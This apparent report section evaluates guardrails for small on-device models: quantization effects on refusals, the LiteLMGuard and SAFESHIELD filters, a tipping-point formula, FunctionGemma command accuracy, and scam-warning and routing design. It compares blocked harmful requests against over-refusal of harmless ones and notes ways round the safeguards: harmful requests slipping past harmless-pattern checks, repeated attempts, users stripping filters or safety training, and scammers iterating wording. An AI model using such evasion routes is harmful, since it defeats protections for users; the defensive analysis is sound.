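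Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 45.0 percent of a set of manipulative prompts before 4-bit quantization and 34.8 percent afterward. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing the two. In a different test, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size became easier to push past a refusal. Qwen3-4B, which SAFESHIELD also uses, showed no significant change.

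Kaya traced these shifts to the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs between versions with the same number of bits. A developer therefore has to test the specific file that users will download. Testing a few prompts won't be enough, because even 8-bit versions changed the outcome for 3 to 10 percent of prompts while the overall rate stayed about the same.

Nakka and colleagues' remedy, LiteLMGuard, is a separate classifier that checks whether the model should answer each request. It has 15 million parameters, making it less than 1 percent of the size of the smallest model they tested. They trained it on 2,440 prompts, half acceptable and half not, that GPT-4o had written about 61 kinds of harm.

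The classifier took about 135 milliseconds per request on three phones and rejected 94 percent of the harmful prompts, including some that used known tricks. Unsafe replies fell by at least 87 percent on average. A reduction of that size would take a model from giving unsafe replies to 80 percent of harmful requests to about 10 percent.

These tests used only harmful prompts, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent. LiteLMGuard was also 97.75 percent accurate on a mix of acceptable and unacceptable prompts, but GPT-4o wrote those too, and real users' questions may be harder to sort. Because the classifier doesn't check the reply, it can't catch a false answer to a harmless question.

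### Four decisions about each request

SAFESHIELD checks both the request and the reply. Suppose a bank uses it, and a customer asks, "Will I get my money back if a thief uses my card?"

The software first decides whether to admit the request. If the wording matches a list of harmless patterns, it lets the request through immediately. Otherwise, it applies rules for known harmful wording and runs Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a model. Either can reject the request. Checking for harmless patterns first reduces needless refusals, but a harmful request that matches one of them skips the other two tests.

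Next, the software chooses how to handle the request by finding similar sample questions and having a language model name the customer's intent. This step reached 82.72 percent accuracy on banking questions. Each intent can have its own instructions. For instance, if a message suggests a risk of self-harm, the software tells the model about the risk before it replies.

The software then searches the bank's documents for a passage that matches the question closely enough. If it finds one, it adds the passage to the prompt. If not, the model answers using only its training. A bank might prefer to send a fixed "can't help" text instead, since a model's training is a poor source for refund rules.

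Finally, the software decides whether to release the reply. Two checks look for harmful content, one by wording and one by meaning. A third generates several more versions of the reply and measures how well they agree, because a model is thought to be less consistent when it makes things up. If the software found evidence earlier, a fourth check uses the small model to judge whether the evidence supports the reply. For example, if the reply promises to refund anything a thief spends, this check should flag it because the bank's terms don't include that promise, and the customer then gets a safe substitute.

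### Fewer harmful replies and more needless refusals

Zhou and colleagues tested SAFESHIELD on 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, and switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Setup | Harmful replies | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15.75% | 2,465 ms |
| All checks | 0.25% | 297 ms |
| No check on replies | 0.25% | 286 ms |
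| No check on requests | 6.75% | 4,008 ms |
| Neither check | 16.5% | 2,436 ms |

The model alone gave 63 harmful replies, and the full system gave one. The check on requests accounted for almost all of this reduction, since removing the check on replies made no difference. The reply check was still a useful backup, reducing harmful replies from 66 to 27 when the request check was off.

The full system looks eight times faster than the model alone only because it rejected most of these requests before the model wrote anything. A harmless request goes through every stage. When requests reached the model, checking the replies raised the average time from about 2.4 to 4.0 seconds.

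A second test used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from another collection. It included NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails with the same model.

| System | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.0% | 1.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 0% |
| SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 10.5% |

SAFESHIELD let through 12 percent of the harmful requests here, far more than on HarmBench, so neither figure describes the system in general. NeMo Guardrails blocked fewer harmful requests than the model did by itself, which shows that adding a layer doesn't always help.

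The number of harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, the model alone would stop 69 of them and refuse about 149 harmless requests. SAFESHIELD would stop 88 and refuse about 1,040. It would refuse about 47 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. That could be worthwhile if the harmful requests were about weapons, but a bank whose harmful requests are mostly insults would probably be better off with the model's own refusals.

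### Finding false statements

Evidence helps a small model answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 400 factual questions, with and without ten passages to search for each. The passages raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 5.0 percent to 69.0 percent. The search was easy because nine of the ten passages were unrelated to the question. Searching a bank's documents could be harder, since they might include last year's refund rules next to this year's.

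The final check needs this evidence as much as the model does. In another experiment with 200 examples, Zhou and colleagues let the model read the passages but withheld them from the check. The check's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent. The share of replies blocked rose from 5.5 to 34.0 percent, and most of the new errors were good replies that the system blocked. The replies it released were about as faithful to the passages as before.

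Such a check would suit Apple's false news summaries, because the original alert is the evidence and is already on the phone. It could test whether the alert supports the false claim that Luigi Mangione shot himself. But a small model that judges its own summary may misread the alert twice.

When the software has no evidence, it can only check whether several versions of a reply agree. Zhou and colleagues tested this check on 400 replies, of which 64 were false. Its AUC was 0.723, the best of the seven methods compared. An AUC of 0.723 means the check rated a random false reply as more suspicious than a random correct one 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

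A developer has to choose a score above which the system blocks a reply. At the threshold Zhou and colleagues chose, the check's F1 was 0.427. F1 combines the share of false replies that a check flags with the share of flagged replies that are false, and a perfect check scores 1. If the check flagged 43 of the 64 false replies, for example, this F1 would mean that it also flagged about 94 correct ones. Agreement is a weak sign of truth because a model that has learned something false can repeat it every time.

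The test used five samples for each reply, which would be slow on a phone. At 30 tokens per second, roughly the speed of the larger model in Palabrita, generating five more 60-token samples one after another would take 10 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues also put together 600 difficult cases to test the whole system.

| Type of case | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Harmful or manipulative requests | 195 of 240 (81%) |
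| Replies that might be unsafe | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Questions that invite false answers | 102 of 105 (97%) |
| Questions that need evidence | 75 of 90 (83%) |
| Harmless requests | 42 of 45 (93%) |
| All cases | 498 of 600 (83%) |

The system did worst on replies whose harm is a matter of judgment, such as comparisons between ethnic groups or prejudice in scientific-sounding language. These replies rarely contain a word or phrase that a filter can look for. The 97 percent for questions that invite false answers can be consistent with the AUC of 0.723 because it measures the final outcome, and the model may have answered many of these questions correctly without help from the check.

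### A formula for predicting bad answers

Checks on a finished reply come late, so Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict when a model is about to go wrong. They published their formula in February in a preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, and the journal *Patterns* published the work in October.

The formula uses the vectors with which a model represents text. The developer writes a few examples of good and bad answers, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat", and averages the vectors for each group. Let *P* be the vector for the prompt, *G* the average good answer and *B* the average bad one. A dot product such as *P*·*G* measures how strongly two vectors align. If *P*·*B* is greater than *P*·*G*, the formula predicts a bad answer immediately. Otherwise, the model starts well but may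 still turn bad if *G*·*B* is greater than *G*·*G*, because each good statement then pulls it toward the bad answer. For a single prompt, the predicted number of good statements before this happens is

*n* = (*P*·*G* − *P*·*B*) / (*G*·*B* − *G*·*G*) × exp((*P*·*G* − *G*·*G*) / *T*),

rounded up, where *T* is a constant that depends on the model's design. With *P* = (0.4, −0.3), *G* = (0.8, 0), *B* = (0.9, 0.5) and *T* = 1, *n* is just under 1, so the model would make one good statement and then a bad one.

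Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters and three loaded questions, about the shape of the Earth, vaccines and hurting people. It was right in 16 of 18 cases, while always predicting an immediate bad answer would have been right in 13. In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21, or 18 out of 19 without two borderline cases. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* gives the figure of 19 out of 21, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 out of 19.

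In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objected that the models were old and basic and that the formula cannot represent safety training. Johnson replied that the models share the design of today's leading systems and that the study included fairly large, billion-parameter models, but only one of the seven had more than a billion parameters. A shared design also doesn't mean the formula works on a model with safety training, which can change how the good and bad answers align.

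The formula would add little computation to each token, but someone has to write examples of good and bad answers for every subject. It also handles negation poorly, since "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the bad answer. This would be a serious weakness at a bank, where "we refund this" and "we don't refund this" may be the right and wrong answers to the same question.

Johnson told Nautilus that a filter for dangerous output doesn't work on a phone without an internet connection. LiteLMGuard shows that a filter on requests can work there. The formula would be worth adding only if it outperformed such filters on current models.

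### Limiting what a model can say, or how often it goes wrong

As long as the code enforces it correctly, a response set puts a bound on what a system can say, however many times an attacker tries. Checks only lower the rate at which bad replies get through. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At SAFESHIELD's HarmBench rate of 0.25 percent, the chance of at least one harmful reply passes 50 percent after 277 attempts. A persistent attacker would probably need fewer, because they can use each refusal to adjust the next request. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on one harmful reply in 400 requests. The true rate for similar requests could plausibly be as high as 1.4 percent. A low rate also doesn't limit how harmful a reply that gets through can be.

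The bound applies only to the wording, so the bank still has to measure how often the bot makes a selection error. Where the response set has no suitable answer, a freely generating model with checks can at least attempt one.

A developer can combine approved answers with free generation. SAFESHIELD's second decision identifies the user's intent, so it is a convenient place to send questions about lost cards to an approved answer and leave general questions to the model. The bound would then hold only for questions the software recognizes. If it misclassifies a question about a lost card as a general one, the customer gets whatever the model writes and the checks let through.

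### When the user controls the device

Both approaches rely on ordinary software around the model, which anyone who fully controls the device can change. They can delete the filter, add an entry to the list of approved answers, or open the model file in a program that has neither. Kaya notes that someone who has the model's parameters can also remove its safety training.

Restrictions on a user's own device therefore work best when the user wants them. They can protect the user from the model's mistakes, or from instructions that someone else has hidden in a web page, but they can't protect other people from a determined user. LiteLMGuard might stop a curious person who asks a harmful question in an app that includes it, but that person can install another app without it.

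If users must not be able to bypass a rule, the developer needs to enforce it on a computer that the users don't control. A bank's server can reject a transfer above the customer's limit, whatever command the phone sends, but no server can block harmful text that a model writes and displays entirely on the phone.

Logs have the same weakness. SAFESHIELD records each decision, which can help a developer testing the system find where a failure began, for example whether the software admitted a request it should have rejected or found the wrong passage. The log is also useful to a clinic that manages its employees' laptops and can prevent them from changing the software. But on a customer's own phone, the owner can erase the log, and a modified app can stop writing one. The developer might then see no entries and be unable to distinguish tampering from an unused phone.

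A complete log doesn't by itself stop harmful requests. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues had SAFESHIELD record its decisions to reject requests without enforcing them. The share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5 to 54.0 percent, although the log contained the same decisions as before.

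## Deciding which phone commands FunctionGemma should handle

FunctionGemma, which Google released in December 2025, turns requests into phone commands. Checks on text can stop a bad reply before anyone reads it, but a mistaken command can send a message to the wrong person. The model has 270 million parameters, less than half as many as the smaller of Palabrita's two models, so a developer has to choose carefully which commands it may run without asking the user.

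### From a spoken request to a command

Google's *FunctionGemma* presents the model as a base that developers train further for their own apps. Google trained it further for Mobile Actions, a demonstration with seven commands. According to Google's *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions*, the commands turn the flashlight on, turn it off, create a contact, send an email, show a place on the map, open the Wi-Fi settings and create a calendar event.

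*On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) gives the example request "Show me the San Francisco airport on map." FunctionGemma accepts only text, so other software first has to transcribe the spoken request. The app then builds a prompt from the date and time, a description of each command, and the request. The map command's description gives its name, `show_map`, and one required argument, `query`, which holds the place to look for. The date doesn't affect the map request, but the model needs it to interpret "tomorrow" in a calendar request.

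The model writes a tool call between two special markers. Without the markers, it looks like this:

`call:show_map{query:San Francisco airport}`

Ordinary code reads the name and the argument and opens the map. The app can also pass the result back to the model, which then generates a sentence for the user describing what happened.

Google's *FunctionGemma model card* reports that a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra takes 0.3 seconds to produce the first token and then generates 126 tokens per second, so a 32-token call would take a little over half a second. But a request can take much longer in an app. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) built an Android app around a version of the model. In informal trials on a Pixel 8 Pro, each request took about 13 seconds, including the command itself and the closing sentence, which is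 longer than most people need to switch on a flashlight by hand.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Google reports that fine-tuning on the Mobile Actions data raised FunctionGemma's accuracy from 58 to 85 percent. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee repeated the test on 961 requests, following Google's published procedure. A response counted as correct only if it named the right commands in the right order and every argument matched the reference exactly. The original model scored 58.8 percent and Google's fine-tuned version scored 90.3 percent. It is unclear why the fine-tuned version scored about 5 points higher than Google reported.

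The fine-tuned model chose the wrong command for about 2 of the 961 requests. In another 91 or so, the command was right but an argument was wrong. Some of these mismatches would be harmless, since a map app can find the same airport under two names, but others could put an appointment on the wrong day.

These results apply only to the seven commands in the training data. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee also wrote a set of fifteen commands, which included phone calls, text messages, screenshots and screen brightness. On these, Google's fine-tuned model scored 17.2 percent, below the original model's 29.3 percent. Even the flashlight stopped working reliably. The fine-tuned model was right for 95.3 percent of requests when the command was called `turn_on_flashlight`, but for only 6.8 percent when it was called `turnOn_light` and appeared among the new commands. (Some requests in the second test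 also asked for something else, so the name may not explain the whole drop.)

After Rezagholizadeh and Samiee fine-tuned the model on their own commands, it scored 76.5 percent. Many of the remaining errors were harmless omissions. For example, the model left out whether to start a phone call at once or only open the dial pad, and the app could safely default to the dial pad. Under a rule that accepted such omissions, accuracy rose to 100 percent.

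That figure overstates accuracy on text messages. The lenient rule ignores missing optional arguments, and the schema lists the text of a message as optional, so a call with the right recipient and no message would count as correct. Under the strict rule, accuracy on text messages was 29.8 percent, partly because the model sometimes shortened long messages. A developer who wants to know how often the phone will send what the user dictated needs a figure between these two.

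Fine-tuning can also teach a model rules it has no other way to learn. In *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026), an office assistant has to choose between searching Google and searching the company's own documents. Someone who asks about the limit for travel meals wants the company's rule, but the original model often chose the wrong search or offered to discuss the policy. The fine-tuned version searched the company's documents. Ji warns that this can fail if the training data is sorted by tool, because a developer who splits the data in half may train the model on one tool and test it on the other.

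Google recommends FunctionGemma for apps that have a defined set of actions, need the speed and privacy of running locally, and can send harder requests to a larger model, and whose developers are ready to fine-tune. These conditions help a developer choose a model, but not decide which of the seven commands it should run without asking, because they leave out the consequences of a mistake.

### Removing implausible commands before the model chooses

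FunctionGemma's developers improved its choices by training it. *Grammar Pruning* (Trifan, Weber and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) instead shortens the list of options for each request. The method needs a schema that names every command, every argument and every value an argument may take.

In one example, a traveler asks for the fare from Los Angeles to New York, which American Airlines flights use a 747, and which airlines leave New York on Monday. Ordinary code compares the request with the schema and finds the cities, the airline, the aircraft and the day. It then removes every command it found nothing for, such as the one about meals, and every value the traveler didn't mention, such as Dallas.

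As the model writes its calls, a mask restricts it to the values still on the list. The model must still work out from the sentence whether "New York" is the departure city or the destination. Each time it uses a value, the software removes that value from the list, which leaves fewer possible mistakes in the next call.

Trifan and colleagues compared this with an ordinary mask that allowed everything in the schema. The next table shows how often Qwen3 models produced exactly the right calls in tests of 103 requests each.

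| Model size | Assistant requests, ordinary mask | Assistant requests, pruned | Flight requests, ordinary mask | Flight requests, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.9% | 91.3% | 6.8% | 69.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.9% | 94.2% | 13.6% | 83.5% |
| 4 billion | 36.9% | 96.1% | 36.9% | 92.2% |

The ordinary mask did badly because a call can follow the schema and still contain details nobody asked for. In related tests with food orders, models added details such as making a coffee decaf. Small models also tended to keep generating text until they reached the length limit. Pruning prevents both problems because the model can use only values from the request and eventually runs out of them. Pruning was also about three times as fast on a desktop graphics card, at roughly one second per request.

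Trifan and colleagues report an average accuracy of over 90 percent, but the smallest models average about 86 percent across these two tests and two with food orders. These figures can't be compared directly with FunctionGemma's 85 percent because the requests were different.

Pruning moves much of the difficulty into the code that searches the request, because the model can't give the right answer if that code misses a value. The code found every value in the two tests above, but Trifan and colleagues note that it would miss "a cup of Joe" if the schema listed only coffee. A phone could supply its contacts and installed apps as lists of values, but nobody can list every message a person might dictate. Pruning also keeps a command only if the request contains a value for one of its required arguments. Ten of Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's fifteen commands, including those for the flashlight,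 take no arguments, so they would need a separate rule.

For commands that take arguments, the app can use pruning to decide when to hand over. If the code finds nothing in the request that any of these commands could use as an argument, the app can ask the user to rephrase without running the model.

### When acting costs less than handing over

Handing over can mean asking the user, opening the right app for them to finish the task, or sending the request to a larger model. Each of these costs something, if only a few seconds. Let *H* be that cost, *W* the cost of a wrong action, and *p* the chance that the model's call is right. Acting costs nothing when the call is right and *W* when it is wrong, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. The app should act if this is less than *H*:

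(1 − *p*) × *W* < *H*, which means *p* > 1 − *H*/*W*.

If handing over a request has a penalty *H* of 1 and a mistake with the flashlight has a penalty of 2, the model needs a 50 percent chance of being right before it acts. If a wrong message to a contact has a penalty of 20, it needs a 95 percent chance. With Google's 85 percent accuracy for both, always acting would give an average penalty of 0.3 per flashlight request and 3.0 per message, compared with 1 for handing either over. The app should therefore switch the flashlight on by itself and hand over the messages.

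The accuracy of each command in Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's retest allows a finer decision. The costs in the next table are invented.

| Command | Accuracy of Google's fine-tuned model | Cost of a mistake | Accuracy needed | Average cost of always acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a place on the map | 74.3% | 2 | 50% | 0.51 |
| Turn on the flashlight | 95.3% | 2 | 50% | 0.09 |
| Create a calendar event | 89.3% | 10 | 90% | 1.07 |
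| Send an email | 96.3% | 20 | 95% | 0.74 |

The map command is the least accurate of the seven, but the app can safely run it because a user who sees the wrong place can search again. The calendar command is far more accurate, though still slightly below the accuracy it needs. Email appears to be accurate enough, but the test had only 134 email requests, and the model got about 5 wrong. The model's true accuracy on similar requests could plausibly be as low as 92 percent, which would not be enough.

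*H*, the penalty for handing over a message, also depends on the situation. For a driver who can't touch the phone, *H* might be 5, which would lower the required accuracy to 75 percent. If the app hands over to a larger model, *H* has to include that model's mistakes. If the larger model gets 5 percent of messages wrong and the penalty for each mistake is 20, this adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to *H*.

The app can also show the finished message and ask the user to confirm it. Suppose that this costs 0.2 each time and that users notice nine out of ten mistakes, which they then correct by hand at a cost of 1. At 85 percent accuracy, the average cost is

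0.2 + 0.15 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.635.

That is a smaller penalty than for sending every message unchecked (3.0) or handing every message over (1). Rezagholizadeh and Samiee likewise recommend confirmation for calls, text messages, emails and opening apps. Confirmation works less well if the app asks about everything, because people who confirm twenty harmless commands a day may stop reading the prompts.

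### Whether the confidence scores can be trusted

So far, the rule uses one accuracy figure for each command, but an app could do better by estimating *p* for each request. Suppose the model is right 99 percent of the time on half of all messages and 71 percent of the time on the other half, for an average of 85 percent. If the app can tell the two halves apart, it can send the first half and hand over the second. Its average cost falls to 0.5 × 0.01 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6.

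This requires a calibrated confidence score, meaning that calls with a score of 99 percent are right 99 percent of the time. If the score were overconfident and those calls were right only 90 percent of the time, the same policy would have a penalty of 1.5, which is worse than handing over every message without using a score.

The simplest score is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the call. It has to include the arguments, because almost all of FunctionGemma's mistakes after fine-tuning were in them. A score for the command's name alone would be close to 100 percent even if the message had the wrong recipient. The app should calculate the score from the probabilities before masking, since masking can make a poor choice look likely.

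Little direct evidence shows whether FunctionGemma's scores are calibrated. Google's model card gives accuracy but no calibration results, and Rezagholizadeh and Samiee scored the finished calls, not the probabilities the model assigned to them. Their most relevant finding is the drop to 17.2 percent on unfamiliar commands. They presume that the fine-tuned model "confidently emits" familiar commands, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings, but they didn't measure that confidence.

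In the earlier MetaTool results, models' confidence stayed high even when no listed tool was right. Scores may therefore be least reliable when a request falls outside what the model can do, which is when the app most needs to hand it over.

A developer can test this by collecting calls that the model scored above the threshold and counting the mistakes. For a threshold of 95 percent, 59 correct calls in a row are enough to be fairly sure, because a model that was right only 95 percent of the time would get all 59 right less than 5 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If one call is wrong, the developer needs 93 calls in total, with no other mistakes. The calls should come from real requests, including some that no command fits.

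Until a score passes such a test, a fixed policy for each command is safer. The app can run the flashlight and map commands directly but ask for confirmation before it sends anything.

### Which tasks suit a small model

Deciding whether to give a task to a small model involves more than accuracy and cost. The next table compares two phone tasks on five points.

| | Switching on the flashlight | Sending a message |
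|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One command fits nearly every request | The command fits, but the text can be anything |
| Cost of a mistake | Small, and the user can undo it | Possibly large, and often permanent |
| Checking | The user sees the result at once | The user has to read the name and the text |
| Variety of requests | A few common phrasings | Nicknames, several languages, dictated text |
| Fallback without a network | The button on the screen | A draft for the user to finish |

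Every request in both FunctionGemma test sets matches one of the commands, but people ask their phones for many other things, so the tests don't measure coverage. On a public benchmark of function calling, the original FunctionGemma correctly declined 73.7 percent of requests that no function fitted, and made a call for 61.1 percent of requests that a function did fit. Google gives neither figure for the fine-tuned version. A developer would have to measure both, because fine-tuning on requests that always end in a command could make the model decline less often.

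FunctionGemma scored lower on the same benchmark when requests were more varied. It scored 61.6 percent on simple calls in the standard tests and 36.2 percent on simple calls in the "live" tests, which use functions and requests contributed by users. The Mobile Actions figures may also overstate how well the model would perform in practice if real users speak less clearly than the test requests. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee used requests from a larger language model, and they expect real requests to contain speech recognition errors and missing details.

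A developer can often make a mistake reversible by changing the command. For example, a phone call command that starts the call immediately could ring the wrong person. If the command instead opens the dial pad with the number filled in, the user can check the number before pressing the call button, and loses only a few seconds if it's wrong.

The fallback has to work offline, when the phone can't reach a larger model in the cloud. For most phone commands, the user can simply open the app and do the task by hand. An assistant for someone who can't see or touch the screen needs a better fallback, such as reading the command aloud and waiting for a yes.

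### Scam warnings in Singapore

Warning people about scams is a very different task for a local model. On October 14, 2026, Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, announced a model that checks conversations on the user's phone for signs of manipulation. People in Singapore lost 410.6 million Singapore dollars to scams in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users*.

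The resulting app, AntiScam Pango, came out as a test version for Android on November 4. The Straits Times' *New GovTech-Google DeepMind app flags potential scams by analysing incoming messages* (2026) reports that the app checks WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS messages. When a conversation looks suspicious, it warns the user and explains which signs it found. It doesn't block or delete anything, and message content stays on the phone unless the user reports it.

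Clubic's *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs* describes a two-stage design. A light program checks each incoming message, and a specialized Gemma model reads more of the conversation only if the program finds something suspicious. This saves battery, but a scam that the light program misses never reaches the Gemma model. A fake recruiter, for instance, may write ordinary messages for days before asking for a fee.

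The handover rule fits this task if a warning counts as handing the decision to the user. Suppose a missed scam is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary warning. The app should then stay silent only if the chance that a conversation is harmless exceeds 1 − 1/1,000, or 99.9 percent. The model therefore needs high confidence to do nothing, rather than to act, as it does with phone commands.

Such a low threshold for warnings produces many false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is a scam, and the app catches 90 percent of scams but also flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, it will give about 11 warnings per 1,000 conversations, and only about 1 in 12 warnings will be right. Under these assumptions, warning people is still far better than staying silent, provided that they keep reading the warnings. If false alarms lead them to ignore half of the warnings, the app prevents half as many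 losses. Clubic noted in October that Google had not published detailed figures on effectiveness or false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how close the real app comes to these invented rates.

On the other points, the task suits a local model fairly well. A wrong warning is easy to dismiss, and the user can check a warning by calling the bank on its official number. Privacy is a strong reason to keep the analysis on the phone. Working offline matters less than for phone commands, because new messages arrive only when the phone has a connection. The user can then also use ScamShield, a government app that checks numbers, messages and links on request.

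Coverage is weaker because the app checks only messages, which may be one part of a scam. In CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices*, the minister Josephine Teo describes a scam that starts on social media, moves to a messaging app, continues by phone and ends with a bank transfer. Unlike people giving phone commands, scammers also change their wording to avoid detection. Anyone can download the app, so a scammer can try different messages on their own phone until one produces no warning. Google plans to keep training the model on new tactics, and GovTech would need to measure its accuracy on recent scams after each round of training.

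### What local models can answer, and what to route elsewhere

FunctionGemma handles a few commands, but larger local models can answer a wide range of questions. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions and requests. For 88.7 percent of these questions and requests, at least one model gave a good answer.

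The 88.7 percent figure assumes that someone always picks a model that succeeds, so it doesn't mean that a phone can handle that share of what people ask. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, handled 71.3 percent, and it needs a computer with far more memory than a phone. It counts as local in the study because it uses fewer than 20 billion of its parameters at a time. Among models that are small as defined here, Qwen3-8B handled 57.5 percent and Qwen3-4B handled 49.6 percent. For chat requests, an answer counted as good if a language model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, so some answers counted as good may have shared the larger model's mistakes.

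Results also depended on the subject. At least one local model gave a good answer to more than 93 percent of questions in creative fields and the humanities, but to only about 60 percent of those in architecture and engineering.

Apps can send the remaining questions to a larger model. Google suggests that FunctionGemma run common commands itself and pass complex requests to a model such as Gemma 3 27B. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million questions, using four local models on Apple computers and Qwen3-235B on a server.

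| Router | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

Each router's savings are relative to sending everything to the server. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call 80 percent a realistic target, citing earlier work that reached 70 to 85 percent.

In the simulation, every question the router gets wrong goes to the large model, so a mistake wastes energy but never gives the user a worse answer. That is why a router that is right 80 percent of the time keeps almost exactly 80 percent of the savings. Real routers also make the opposite mistake and leave a hard question with a small model. Local models could answer 807 of every 1,000 questions in the simulation. A router that was right 80 percent of the time on both kinds of question would send 161 of those 807 to the server unnecessarily,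 wasting a little energy. It would also keep 39 of the other 193 on the device, where users would get bad answers.

The handover rule also applies to these two mistakes. If a bad answer is much worse than a call to the server, the router should send more questions there and accept smaller savings. In a private conversation, the user may prefer a weaker local answer to sending the text to a company, so *H* is higher and the router should keep more questions local.

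### When to test a restriction again

The share of questions that the best local model could answer rose from 23.2 percent in 2023 to 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025. These figures overstate the pace for phones, because the 2025 model was much larger than the 2024 one. Among models with about 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 48.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, the best local model of 2024, to 57.5 percent for Qwen3-8B in 2025. Qwen3-4B, with half the parameters, scored slightly higher than the Llama model. A gain of about 9 points in a year is enough for the phone to do some tasks it previously had to hand over. The newest models in the study date from October 2025, so current ones can probably do more.

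A yearly test would catch this kind of progress, but many changes can make a restriction too loose or too strict much sooner. One such change is a new model file. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee measured accuracy on unquantized models, but their app runs a version with 8-bit parameters, so their figures don't strictly describe the model on the phone. The flashlight results suggest that renaming a command can also make a restriction too loose or too strict.

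Adding commands can also make the model less accurate on the old ones, which a developer who tested only the new commands would not notice. When Rezagholizadeh and Samiee trained one model on both sets of commands, its accuracy on Google's seven was 82.3 percent, compared with 90.3 percent for Google's specialist model. For email, it was 87.3 percent instead of 96.3 percent. With a penalty of 20 per mistake, sending every email without confirmation would have an average penalty of 2.5 instead of 0.74, so the app should ask for confirmation again.

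The harm a mistake causes can change even if the model stays the same. If a company adds payments to a messaging app, choosing the wrong recipient may cost the user money. FunctionGemma then needs to be more accurate, and a command it was previously allowed to handle may no longer qualify.

The developer can keep a set of real requests for each command, add requests that the app recently got wrong or handed over, and run the set after every such change. Tightening a restriction takes less evidence than removing one. A few serious mistakes are reason enough to bring back the confirmation screen, but removing it for the email command, which has a 95 percent threshold, requires at least 59 correct emails in a row on the exact file that users will download.
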